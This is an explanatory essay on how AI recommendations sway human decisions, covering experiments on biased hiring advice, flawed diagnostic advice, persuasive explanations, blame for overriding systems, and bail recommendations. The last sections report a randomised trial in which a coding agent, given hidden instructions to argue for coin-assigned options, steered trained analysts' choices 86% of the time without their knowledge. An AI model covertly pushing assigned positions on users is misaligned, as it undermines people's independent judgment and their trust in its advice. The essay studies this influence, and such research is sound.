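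These simulations use invented data, mostly simple linear relationships, and a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees one prediction. They show that harm is possible under good conditions but not how common it is. The same error can occur in personnel work. Suppose software predicts that career changers will leave within a year, and the company is deciding whether to give them mentors. A manager who wrongly believes that earlier career changers had mentors will conclude that mentoring doesn't help.

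### Choosing between equally good candidates

People are not perfect Bayesians, so we also need experiments. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 people in the United States. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate's résumé was written for a different occupation, and the AI never recommended him.

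Participants first chose without AI. In three later rounds they saw simulated AI recommendations, which were balanced between the two groups, moderately biased or completely biased. The moderate bias in favour of White candidates matched the rates at which three real language models preferred them in a separate test. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The researchers could therefore estimate how often White candidates were in the majority:

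| AI recommendation | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Balanced | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75.0% | 70.4% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Recommends only White candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Recommends only the other group | 9.3% | 13.8% |

The "flip rate" is how much more often people choose an option when the AI favours it than when the AI favours the alternative. With completely biased recommendations, the flip rate was about 81 percentage points for high-status jobs and 71 for low-status jobs.

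These effects on choices are very large, but the effects on beliefs may have been small. The four candidates were so similar that even weak evidence for one of them could have decided the choice. No single choice counts as overreliance either, because overreliance means following a wrong recommendation and all four candidates were suitable. Using the AI to break a tie is sensible with four minutes to decide. But thousands of individually reasonable tie-breaks that favour the same racial group amount to racial discrimination.

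More worryingly, the recommendations also influenced people who had a low opinion of them. Among participants who said afterwards that the recommendations were of poor quality, the estimated probability of preferring White candidates for high-status jobs was still 44.6 points lower when the AI recommended only the other group than without AI. Participants who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when a completely biased AI followed common racial stereotypes, but by 49.3 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resisted the bias they found most obvious. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and people may follow advice they doubt for other reasons, such as fear of blame.

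Most participants were not experienced recruiters, so professionals might do better. Because the AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, we can't tell from the experiment how often people accept a plainly bad recommendation.

### Wrong advice for trained doctors

Diagnosis allows a more direct test, because researchers can write cases with known answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a study of 44 physicians trained in using AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group's recommendations had no errors, while the other group's had deliberate errors in three cases.

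The newsletter AI-Rx reports that physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those given flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. The difference was 18.3 points for the diagnosis they ranked first. The newsletter attributes the loss to "AI exposure", but both groups had AI. The trial compared good advice with partly bad advice, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better without any.

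This is overreliance in the strict sense, since three of the six recommendations were wrong and the physicians' accuracy fell. If the three correct recommendations did no harm, the average loss of 14 points means a loss of about 28 points in the three cases with wrong ones. This happened even though the physicians had training and were free to ignore the system.

But half of the recommendations were wrong, and the physicians had little reason to expect so many errors. Suppose a physician working alone is right in 75% of cases and her software is right in 90%. If she can't tell which cases the software gets wrong, she does best by always following it, although she will then follow a wrong recommendation one time in ten. Her reliance becomes unreasonable when she has evidence of an error, or could easily get it, and still accepts the recommendation. The trial's result therefore shows the danger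 of bad advice but doesn't reliably estimate the average harm from using AI.

### Whether explanations help

Showing people the reasons for an AI recommendation may not help them tell good recommendations from bad ones. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI, and predictions from deliberately biased models lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw images that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two groups could easily have been due to chance.

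Those explanations were coloured patches on an X-ray, which are hard to interpret, but language models can now write their reasons in plain English. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested such reasons in a real competition run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. The 228 screeners, 72 of whom were experts, decided which of 48 health proposals met the standard for the next stage. They worked alone, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with such a recommendation and a written rationale.

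Screeners who saw GPT-4's recommendations were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those who did not. Adding a written rationale made no significant difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass, or a failure on an objective criterion, which screeners could check against facts. When it recommended failure on a subjective criterion, which was harder to check, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. The effects were similar for experts and non-experts.

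When GPT-4 recommended failure on an objective criterion, screeners who clicked around more were also more likely to override the recommendation, especially if it came with a rationale. Checking may have led them to override it, or those who already disagreed may have been looking for evidence to support their view.

A later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and also considers their quality. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the research by the consultancy Okoone, reports that screeners who worked without AI and did not see GPT-4's recommendation matched it 54% of the time, compared with roughly 75% for screeners who saw it. Showing the recommendation therefore cut disagreement by nearly half, from 46% to about 25%.

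Much of that deference was reasonable. In the 2025 paper, both groups with AI made better decisions than screeners working alone, and rationales brought no further improvement. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that in the latest version, however, recommendations alone improved decisions, while recommendations with a rationale did not. Screeners who read a rationale were particularly likely to accept a recommendation to reject, and they turned down more proposals that an expert panel wanted to advance.

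In both versions, rationales increased compliance without improving quality. The versions differ on whether a recommendation with a rationale is still better than no AI, and I would not rely much on either answer. Quality was judged by expert opinion, and nobody knows yet which health projects would have succeeded, so screeners who rejected a proposal the experts liked were not necessarily wrong.

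Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. Their 320 participants predicted either whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 67% to 76% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

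Participants who saw neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction, but accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. An exploratory analysis suggests that the gains and losses roughly cancelled out because explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The explanations meant to be extremely persuasive slowed participants down and led them to agree with the AI less often than the neutral ones did, perhaps because participants found them unconvincing.

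Bayes' rule helps to make sense of these results. A convincing explanation is evidence for a recommendation only to the extent that

$$\frac{P(\text{convincing explanation} \mid \text{recommendation right})}{P(\text{convincing explanation} \mid \text{recommendation wrong})}$$

is greater than 1. A language model can write a fluent case for almost any answer, so this ratio may be close to 1. A reader who is more confident after reading such a case has made much the same mistake as the recruiter who counted one test result twice.

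An explanation is more useful when it contains a fact the reader can act on. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants acting as loan officers used an AI's predictions of default to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have maximised profit. They were therefore acting out of concern for fairness, not correcting a faulty forecast.

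People also have to want an explanation for it to change their judgement. When participants' bonuses depended on whether borrowers repaid, they asked for the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations, which spared them from learning how the AI treated different borrowers. They avoided explanations less when these were presented as purely financial or when the borrowers' demographic details were hidden. In a secondary experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these added to their private information and made their decisions more accurate, because they failed to think through how each possible explanation would change what they did.

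## Why people go along with advice they doubt

A loan officer thinks an applicant will probably repay, but the bank's software recommends refusing the loan. Even after taking the recommendation into account, she thinks the loan is worth making. She refuses it anyway, because she knows that if she approves it and the borrower defaults, her manager will ask why she ignored the system. Nobody will question a refusal, because an applicant who gets no loan can't default on it.

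The recommendation changed her choice by changing how much she would mind making a mistake. Belief updating explains how she estimated the risk, but she had already settled on that estimate when she gave in. In 2022, Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess proposed a model of people in her position. They call such preferences "recommendation-dependent", meaning that how much a person minds an error depends on what the system recommended.

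### The loan officer's cut-off

Suppose a good loan earns the bank 20 and a default loses it 80. If the officer puts the probability of default at $p$, the loan is worth making when

$$20(1-p) > 80p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{20}{20+80} = 20\%.$$

Now the software recommends a refusal, and a default after an override would cost the officer 160: the bank's loss of 80 plus another 80 in blame. She approves only when

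$$20(1-p) > 160p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{20}{20+160} \approx 11.1\%.$$

The officer therefore refuses every applicant whose default risk is between 11.1% and 20%, although nobody's estimate of that risk has changed. For an applicant at 15%, the bank would expect to gain 5 (0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 80), but the officer expects to lose 7 because she counts a default as a loss of 160. If she refuses a hundred such applicants, the bank gives up an expected 500, and its records show only a hundred decisions that agree with the system.

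McLaughlin and Spiess's general model has two players. The principal (the bank) chooses the rule by which the system turns its data into a recommendation. The agent (the officer) sees the recommendation, the file, and some private information, perhaps from meeting the applicant. She then picks a safe action or a risky one. Refusing a good borrower costs $c_I$, and lending to a defaulter costs $c_{II}$. The bank and the officer agree on these costs, but she alone feels an extra cost when her error went against the recommendation: $\Delta_I$ for a wrong refusal and $\Delta_{II}$ for a wrong approval. Her cut-offs are

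$$p^{\text{approve}} = \frac{c_I + \Delta_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta_I}, \qquad p^{\text{refuse}} = \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta_{II}},$$

depending on what the system recommended.

The model assumes that she interprets the recommendation correctly, so the extra blame causes all of the distortion, and without it the recommendation could never do harm. As the blame grows, she follows the system more often and the bank does worse, because she stops acting on things that only she knows. If the blame is heavy enough and her information is much better than the system's, the bank would do better to give her no recommendation at all.

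The distortion is worst in uncertain cases. An officer who is sure the borrower will repay doesn't expect a default, so the risk of blame doesn't deter her.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two origins for the extra costs, one of which is institutional. A bad outcome may lead to an audit or a lawsuit, and a manager who hired a poor performer can defend herself more easily if every assessment was favourable. Wrongly refusing a borrower or rejecting an applicant probably carries a smaller penalty, because these mistakes leave little evidence.

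The other source is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Someone who treats the recommended option as her starting point will dislike doing worse than that option more than she likes doing better. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, a default after an override feels like a loss of 160 instead of 80, so an officer whom nobody would blame would still have the same 11.1% cut-off. In that case, a bank's promise not to punish failed overrides would not change her decisions.

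### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

This mechanism is hard to observe because most organisations introduce a prediction and a recommendation together, but Kentucky's courts introduced them separately. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) covers about 131,000 initial bail decisions made there from March 2011 to June 2013. A court officer would phone a judge with the facts of a case and could also report the defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested, which a points-based checklist rated as low, moderate or high. The judge then decided within a few minutes.

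In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. The checklist stayed the same, and high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, serve as a comparison group. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%, among low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. Judges already had access to the risk levels, so the increase suggests that the recommendation did more than inform them.

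The law also required judges to hear the risk levels, which had been optional, so some judges may have been responding to new information. To estimate how many, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Judges appear to have used the labels in about 80% of cases before the law. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points near the boundary between moderate and high risk, an increase of roughly 30% to 40% over the base rate there of 16%.

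Albright also examined people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A "low risk" label could hardly have surprised a judge in these cases, yet lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 66%.

Judges could override the recommendation with little effort, by saying "flight risk" to the officer on the phone and setting money bail. Albright's proposed explanation is that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability. If a released defendant commits a crime, everyone can see the judge's mistake, but a detained defendant has no chance to prove her wrong. Once the legislature has recommended release, she can share the blame with it. In the loan example, the equivalent is a recommendation to approve that reduces the loan officer's loss on a default from 80 to 40, which would raise her cut-off from 20% to 33.3%.

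This explanation fits the results, but Albright infers it from the judges' decisions and does not measure their fear of blame. The recommendation came from a statute, so some judges may have felt they ought to do what the legislature wanted. Others may have learned how lenient the state expected them to be. The study gives strong evidence that something other than new information about defendants changed the decisions, and weaker evidence that it was fear of blame.

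Albright cites similar evidence from other settings. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl found that even miscalculated sentencing recommendations affected sentences. David Hausman found that US immigration authorities released 50% fewer people after their system stopped recommending release, although its risk predictions changed at the same time. In Milwaukee, a defendant released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

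Judges don't always defer, however. Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 criminal judges and other legal officials about a tool for predicting reoffending. An account from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes judges who routinely ignored the tool and called it "useless" or "a waste of time". Some didn't know their courts were supposed to use it. A judge risks little by overriding a recommendation that nobody else will look at. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) argues that judges use risk scores to manage their legitimacy amid bureaucratic, legal and political demands. If so, they would rely on a score only when it protects them.

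### How jurors judge an override

If people follow advice they doubt to avoid blame, those who assign blame should judge a mistake more harshly when it went against a recommendation. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public acting as mock jurors. Some considered a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. Just over 56% sided with the patient's lawyers when the case did not mention AI, compared with half when an AI system had also missed the bleed and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it.

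The radiologist made the same mistake every time, so the AI's finding alone made jurors more likely to side against the radiologist. Jurors were more forgiving when they knew the AI could be wrong. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's all-clears were wrong cut support for the patient's side from a half to a third.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked US adults about a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or one five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice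 Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new US participants, German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

The average ratings are easiest to interpret when we hold the treatment constant and change only the AI's advice:

| Who judged | Standard dose: AI agreed | Standard dose: AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose: AI agreed | Nonstandard dose: AI disagreed |
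|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | about 6.1 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In every pair, participants thought the same treatment less reasonable when the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice. Two of the eight differences, those for German doctors judging the standard dose and German adults judging the nonstandard dose, could easily be due to chance. Participants in the 2020 sample even thought it more reasonable for a doctor to give five times the normal dose on the AI's advice than to keep to the normal dose against it.

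Tacconelli and colleagues describe their US results as a replication. The general pattern did recur, but the penalty for overriding the AI fell from 1.22 points to 0.42. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the samples may have differed in other ways, since Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of their participants for failing comprehension checks. Either way, it would be unwise to use the 2020 figures to measure how harsh jurors are now.

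These experiments show how people assign blame after harm has occurred. A doctor choosing a treatment must also consider how likely harm is, so one who is confident that the AI is wrong may still be safer overriding it. Real jurors would also hear expert witnesses. Jurors' attitudes can influence a doctor only if she anticipates them, which these experiments did not test.

Blame also depends on what the person did before disagreeing. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants considered another hypothetical lawsuit. They were significantly more likely to side with the patient if the radiologist using AI had read the images once instead of twice. Michael Bernstein, who led the Brown experiment and worked on this one, told AJMC (2026) that a second reading takes practices time but should reduce liability.

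### Memos, deadlines and targets

Organisations can also charge for overrides directly, as with the memo that the recruiter had to write before looking beyond her shortlist. Suppose the loan officer must write one whenever she approves a loan against the system's advice, and the work costs her the equivalent of 5. Leaving blame aside, she approves when

$$20(1-p) - 80p > 5, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 15\%.$$

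If the memo required for each override costs her 20 or more, she will refuse everyone the system recommends refusing, including people she is certain would repay. She has to write the memo whether she is right or wrong, so the requirement can make her follow advice she knows is mistaken. Blame does not have this effect, because she is blamed only for overrides that go wrong.

A memo could also protect her, as the second reading protected the radiologist. If writing it adds a loss of 5 but reduces her loss from a failed override from 160 to 100, her cut-off rises from 11.1% to 12.5%, so the requirement makes overriding slightly easier. Whether a real memo has this effect depends on whether managers later treat it as proof of careful thought or as an admission of fault.

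Time pressure gives the officer another reason not to write the memo, because other applicants wait during the half hour it takes. It also leaves her with less information of her own. An hour of phone calls might have lowered her estimate of an applicant's default risk from 15% to 5%, where she would have approved the loan despite the possible blame. Without the calls, her estimate stays at 15% and she rejects the loan to avoid blame.

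Accountability can make people more or less willing to question AI advice, depending largely on what they must answer for. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) also describes a theoretical paper from a team led by the University of Bath, which proposes that time pressure encourages managers to hand too much of their thinking to generative AI, while accountability encourages them to question its answers. The jury experiments suggest that accountability can have the opposite effect. If the bank asks officers for an explanation only after an override has failed, they are safest following the system. Following it gives them no such protection if they must explain a sample of all their decisions.

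Performance targets could have similar effects, although the case for this is mostly theoretical. If the number of overrides is limited, the officer may save one for a better case next week. A bonus scheme can also make her cautious, even if it has no rule about overrides. If it charges her the full 80 for a default but credits her with only 10 for a good loan, her cut-off is 10/90, or 11.1% again. The bank could distinguish this effect from that of blame for overriding by looking at applications that came with no recommendation, where only the bonus scheme would make her stricter. Albabtain (2026), in *Strategic Adoption of AI-Enabled Decision-Making Systems*, plans experiments and fieldwork on how the freedom to override interacts with accountability and incentives.

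### Recommending less often

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the best recommendation generally differs from the decision the system would make on its own. If a bank's officers too readily follow recommendations to refuse, the bank should have the system recommend refusal less often than its predictions would justify.

McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest that the system should sometimes make no recommendation. It could recommend approval for low-risk applicants, refusal for high-risk ones, and neither for the rest. They prove that if officers face no extra blame when the system makes no recommendation, some policy of this type does at least as well as both the officer alone and the system alone.

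Replacing the recommendation with a numerical score doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a loan officer who sees "risk: 74%" may expect as much trouble for ignoring it as for ignoring the word "refuse". Hiding middling scores can then improve her decisions, even though it gives her less information. If she already sees the full score, adding a recommendation can distort her choice but not improve it, as long as she and the bank agree on how bad each kind of error is.

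McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) developed the idea further with an online experiment that simulated hiring. They describe each person's response by whether she complies with a recommendation and what she would choose without one. The designer can then save recommendations for cases where compliance is likely to improve on the person's unaided choice. They argue that this approach helps explain why some recommendation algorithms in the experiment performed better than others.

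If the system makes no recommendation on difficult cases, the bank gets no help with them, even though they may be why it bought the system. The officer may also come to read a missing recommendation as a warning, in which case approving without one would carry some blame as well.

### When a costly override is useful

The example so far assumes that the officer's own estimate is right. Suppose the applicants she puts at 15% default 25% of the time. Each of these loans would lose the bank an average of 0.25 × 80 − 0.75 × 20, or 5. Rejecting these applicants for fear of blame would then save the bank that loss, rather than forgo an average profit of 5 per applicant as before.

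There is good evidence that many overrides are mistakes. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test when hiring low-skilled service workers. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who went against the test's recommendations more often hired workers who left sooner. Managers may have had useful private impressions of the applicants, but on average their exceptions did not lead to hires who stayed longer.

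*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found a similar pattern in bail decisions. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random.

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, where merchants could override a data-driven tool for choosing stock. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They lowered it for mature and declining products but raised it for products in their growth stage, probably because a new product has little sales history for a tool to learn from, while a merchant may know why customers have started to ask for it.

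These results support discouraging overrides where the system has a long record of similar cases, conditions are stable and people know little that the system doesn't. They apply less well to a senior appointment, a new kind of loan or a market that has just changed. The system's target must also match the organisation's aims. Staying in a job is a reasonable measure of success for a call centre worker, but a manager hiring a researcher might prefer someone brilliant who will leave in two years.

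Even where overrides are bad on average, charging everyone the same amount to override would also discourage the tenth of judges who did not underperform the algorithm and the merchants who were right about growing products. An organisation with enough data could instead make overriding easier for new products than for old ones.

Deference can also be useful when the decision-maker and the organisation want different things. Before Kentucky's law, judges granted lenient bail in only 32% of cases, but the law recommended it for about 90% of defendants. When judges followed the recommendation against their own inclinations, their decisions came closer to what the legislature wanted. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge this possibility, since they assume that both sides agree on how serious errors are when they find that deference is wasteful.

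### Whether confidence is a good guide

None of these three studies tested a penalty for overriding. Raising the penalty would lead the loan officer to give up overrides in the range from 11.1% to 20% and keep those in which she was more confident. This would improve the average override only if she is more often right when she is more confident.

Salvador describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. In it, 440 people had a short conversation with another player and decided how much money to give them. They then predicted how much the other player had given them and rated their confidence. Next they saw an estimate labelled as coming from AI, which the researchers had set above or below the participant's own, and made a final prediction.

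People were less confident in their answers after receiving the advice, and confidence fell further among those who rejected it and kept their own answer. This loss of confidence is different from fear of blame, but the two could reinforce each other in an office, because an officer who is less sure she is right will think she is more likely to make a mistake she could be blamed for.

The experiment also compared people whose confidence matched their accuracy with those whose confidence did not. In the well-matched group, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. In the poorly matched group, confidence made less difference to whether people took the advice. A charge for overriding should therefore work better on the first group, who already tend to resist advice when they have good reason to.

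Every participant received advice, so the experiment can't show how much confidence would have fallen if people had answered the same question twice without it. The advice also always disagreed with them. In an earlier experiment with 458 people who classified images, *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making* found that AI advice could make people overconfident, and that showing them how certain the AI was reduced the problem. To find out which effect its own system has, a bank could ask officers to record their risk estimates before and after they see the recommendation. It could then check whether borrowers repaid the loans on which officers felt surest about overriding the recommendation.

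## How one recommendation shapes the decisions that follow

When the loan officer refuses an applicant to avoid blame, the effect stops with that applicant. Other recommendations also change later decisions, including ones on which the AI gives no advice. They can remove options before a person chooses, or settle an upstream decision, an earlier choice that determines the options or evidence available to a later one. They can also change the person's habits or confidence, which then affect her next decision.

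These effects differ in what it takes to undo them. If a system has removed options, someone can restore them, for example by giving the recruiter all 200 files. An earlier decision stands until someone notices it and reconsiders it. A person whose judgement has changed will keep deciding differently even when she has every file and the AI has been removed.

### Removing options

The recruiter's system cuts 200 applicants to ten, so it removes 95% of the options before she makes any choice. This makes her own part look tiny, but she then cuts ten applicants to one, which removes 90% of those remaining. The two percentages are hard to compare because they apply to different totals. Information theory solves this problem by counting in bits, where one bit of narrowing halves the number of possibilities:

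$$\log_2 200 = \log_2 \frac{200}{10} + \log_2 10, \quad \text{or} \quad 7.6 \approx 4.3 + 3.3.$$

By this count the system does 4.3 of the 7.6 bits of narrowing, or 57%, and the recruiter does the other 43%.

The calculation treats all 200 applicants as equally likely to get the job. Suppose 150 of them lack a licence that the job requires, and the recruiter would have rejected them at a glance. That leaves 50 real candidates. Cutting 50 to ten takes 2.3 bits, so the system's share of the narrowing among real candidates falls to 41%.

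The system's share could also be higher than 57%, because the count leaves out the order of the list. If the order leads the recruiter to pick the top name half the time, and she picks each of the other nine equally often, 2.6 bits of uncertainty about her choice remain once she has the list. The order therefore removes another 0.7 bits, which raises the system's share to 66%.

More importantly, the count measures how much of the choice the system makes, but not how good that choice is. Drawing ten names at random would also narrow the pool by 4.3 bits, and the best applicant would have a 5% chance of making the list. A good ranking system might include the best applicant 90% of the time and would still narrow the pool by the same 4.3 bits. A company therefore also needs to know how good the excluded applicants are.

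Leaving applicants off the shortlist also excludes them from later decisions. If the chosen candidate turns the job down, the recruiter will probably call the runner-up, who comes from the same shortlist of ten. If she has to decide whether to raise the salary or advertise again, she will judge by the people she has met. After a month she could still ask for the other 190 files, but some of those applicants will have taken other jobs.

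The recruiter also has less information for challenging the AI's shortlist than participants had for challenging its recommendations in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues. Those participants had all five résumés and could compare a recommended candidate with one the AI had passed over, whereas the recruiter can compare the ten shortlisted candidates only with each other.

### Settling an upstream decision

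A recommendation can decide a later choice by determining what counts as evidence, even if it rules out none of the options. Suppose the recruiter asks a language model, before she advertises the job, how the company should measure success in it. The model suggests checking whether the new employee stays for two years, and she agrees. When she compares two finalists six weeks later, the one who has spent eight years with the same employer looks stronger than the one who did brilliant work at four companies, although the model has given no opinion of either.

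*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial that followed decisions of this kind through to a final recommendation. The researchers published it with Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, the coding agent the participants used. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), they wanted to test the assumption that the expert still decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence, even if an agent writes the code and runs the numbers.

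The researchers asked fifty analysts with experience of estimating cause and effect from data to advise a fictional farming cooperative on its advisory service for members. Some further details come from 新智元's Chinese news report on the paper, *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). About 40% of the members had signed up for the service, and the board wanted to know whether to roll it out to everyone or discontinue it. A rollout would be worthwhile if the service raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but the board had not defined productivity.

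The analysts therefore had to make four choices before they could produce an estimate. A competent analyst could defend either option in each:

| Decision | Options | Analysts who chose the option their agent favoured |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Every farm equally, or larger producers more heavily | 90% |
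| How to compare farms | Changes before and after enrolment, or levels with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms only, or the full membership | 81% |

For each analyst and each decision, a virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and a fifth flip determined whether it would favour rollout or discontinuation. The agent had hidden instructions to raise its preferred option when the analysis reached the relevant decision and to make the strongest honest case for it. It could not invent data or conceal unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted that position. The analysts did not know that the agent had been assigned a side.

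Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts' choices matched the coin 86% of the time. If the agent had made no difference, they would have matched it about half the time.

### From agreement to the flip rate

An agreement rate of 86% overstates the agent's influence, because an analyst who ignored the agent would still match it half the time by luck. The flip rate corrects for this. Call the two options A and B. Let $x$ be the share of analysts who choose A when the agent favours A, and $y$ the share who choose A when it favours B. The flip rate is $x - y$. Since a fair coin sends the agent each way equally often, and an analyst agrees with an agent that favours B by not choosing A,

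$$\text{agreement} = \frac{x + (1 - y)}{2} = \frac{1 + (x - y)}{2}.$$

Rearranging gives

$$x - y = 2 \times \text{agreement} - 1 = 2 \times 0.86 - 1 = 0.72.$$

The agent's preference therefore changed the probability of choosing an option by 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the opposite coin toss would have changed the analyst's choice in 72 of 100 decisions. The coin made no difference in the other 28, but 14 of those choices matched it anyway, which gives the total of 86 matches.

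Wilson and colleagues found similarly high flip rates in their hiring experiment, but their participants had only four minutes and most were not experienced recruiters. The analysts had relevant training, the full data and usually about an hour. The tasks differ too much to compare the rates directly, but the agent still influenced the analysts despite their time and training.

### Analysts who already had a view

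KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent stated its preference first in 77% of the decisions, probably before many analysts had formed a view. In 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency of a discussion to stay close to the first number or proposal, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974.

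The agent also changed the minds of analysts who already had a preference. In the 38 cases where an analyst stated a preference before the agent did, 60% of analysts switched when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the effect of disagreement at 53 percentage points.

In an account by Tamkin, relayed by 新智元, an analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading background material and writing a detailed plan. Claude Code coded the plan, then argued for changing two of the main decisions. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

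Switching was not necessarily a mistake, because the agent gave real arguments for a defensible option and a good analyst should be willing to learn from a colleague. But the agent would have argued just as well for the other option if the coin had landed differently, so its willingness to make the case was no evidence about which option was better. The analysts had no way of knowing this. According to KIberblick, the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the alternative.

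### How four choices become one conclusion

A strong influence on each of several decisions soon adds up. If an analyst follows each of the agent's four preferences with a probability of 86%, and the four decisions are independent, the chance that she follows all of them is

$$0.86^4 \approx 0.55,$$

compared with $0.5^4$, or about 6%, if the agent has no influence. She would follow at least three of the four 90% of the time, compared with 31% by chance.

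Independence is assumed here for convenience and has not been shown. Some analysts may have trusted the agent throughout while others resisted it throughout, in which case more than 55% would have followed it every time. The agreement rates for the separate decisions put the share who followed all four preferences between 45% and 81%. It cannot be higher because only 81% followed the preference on coverage, and it cannot be lower because the shares who departed from the agent on each decision add up to 55%.

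These choices mattered because each could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. Suppose yield per hectare gives a gain of 5%, yield relative to costs gives 2%, and nothing else affects the result. Analysts who use yield per hectare will then recommend a rollout, and those who use yield relative to costs will recommend discontinuing the service. If analysts agree with the agent's choice of measure 92% of the time, the flip rate is 84 points (92% minus 8%). The agent would therefore also shift the final recommendation by 84 points, even though it never mentioned a rollout.

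In the trial itself, the agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was much weaker. When it favoured a rollout, 54% of analysts recommended one, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuation. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the difference at 17 points (the two percentages are rounded), with a p-value of 0.069. If the agent's final preference had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear in about 7% of such trials. That is above the usual 5% threshold, but with only 50 analysts, a real but modest effect could easily fail to meet it.

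The agent may also have led some people to recommend a policy that their own estimate did not support. The estimated effect was 23 points, but it was even less certain (p = 0.110).

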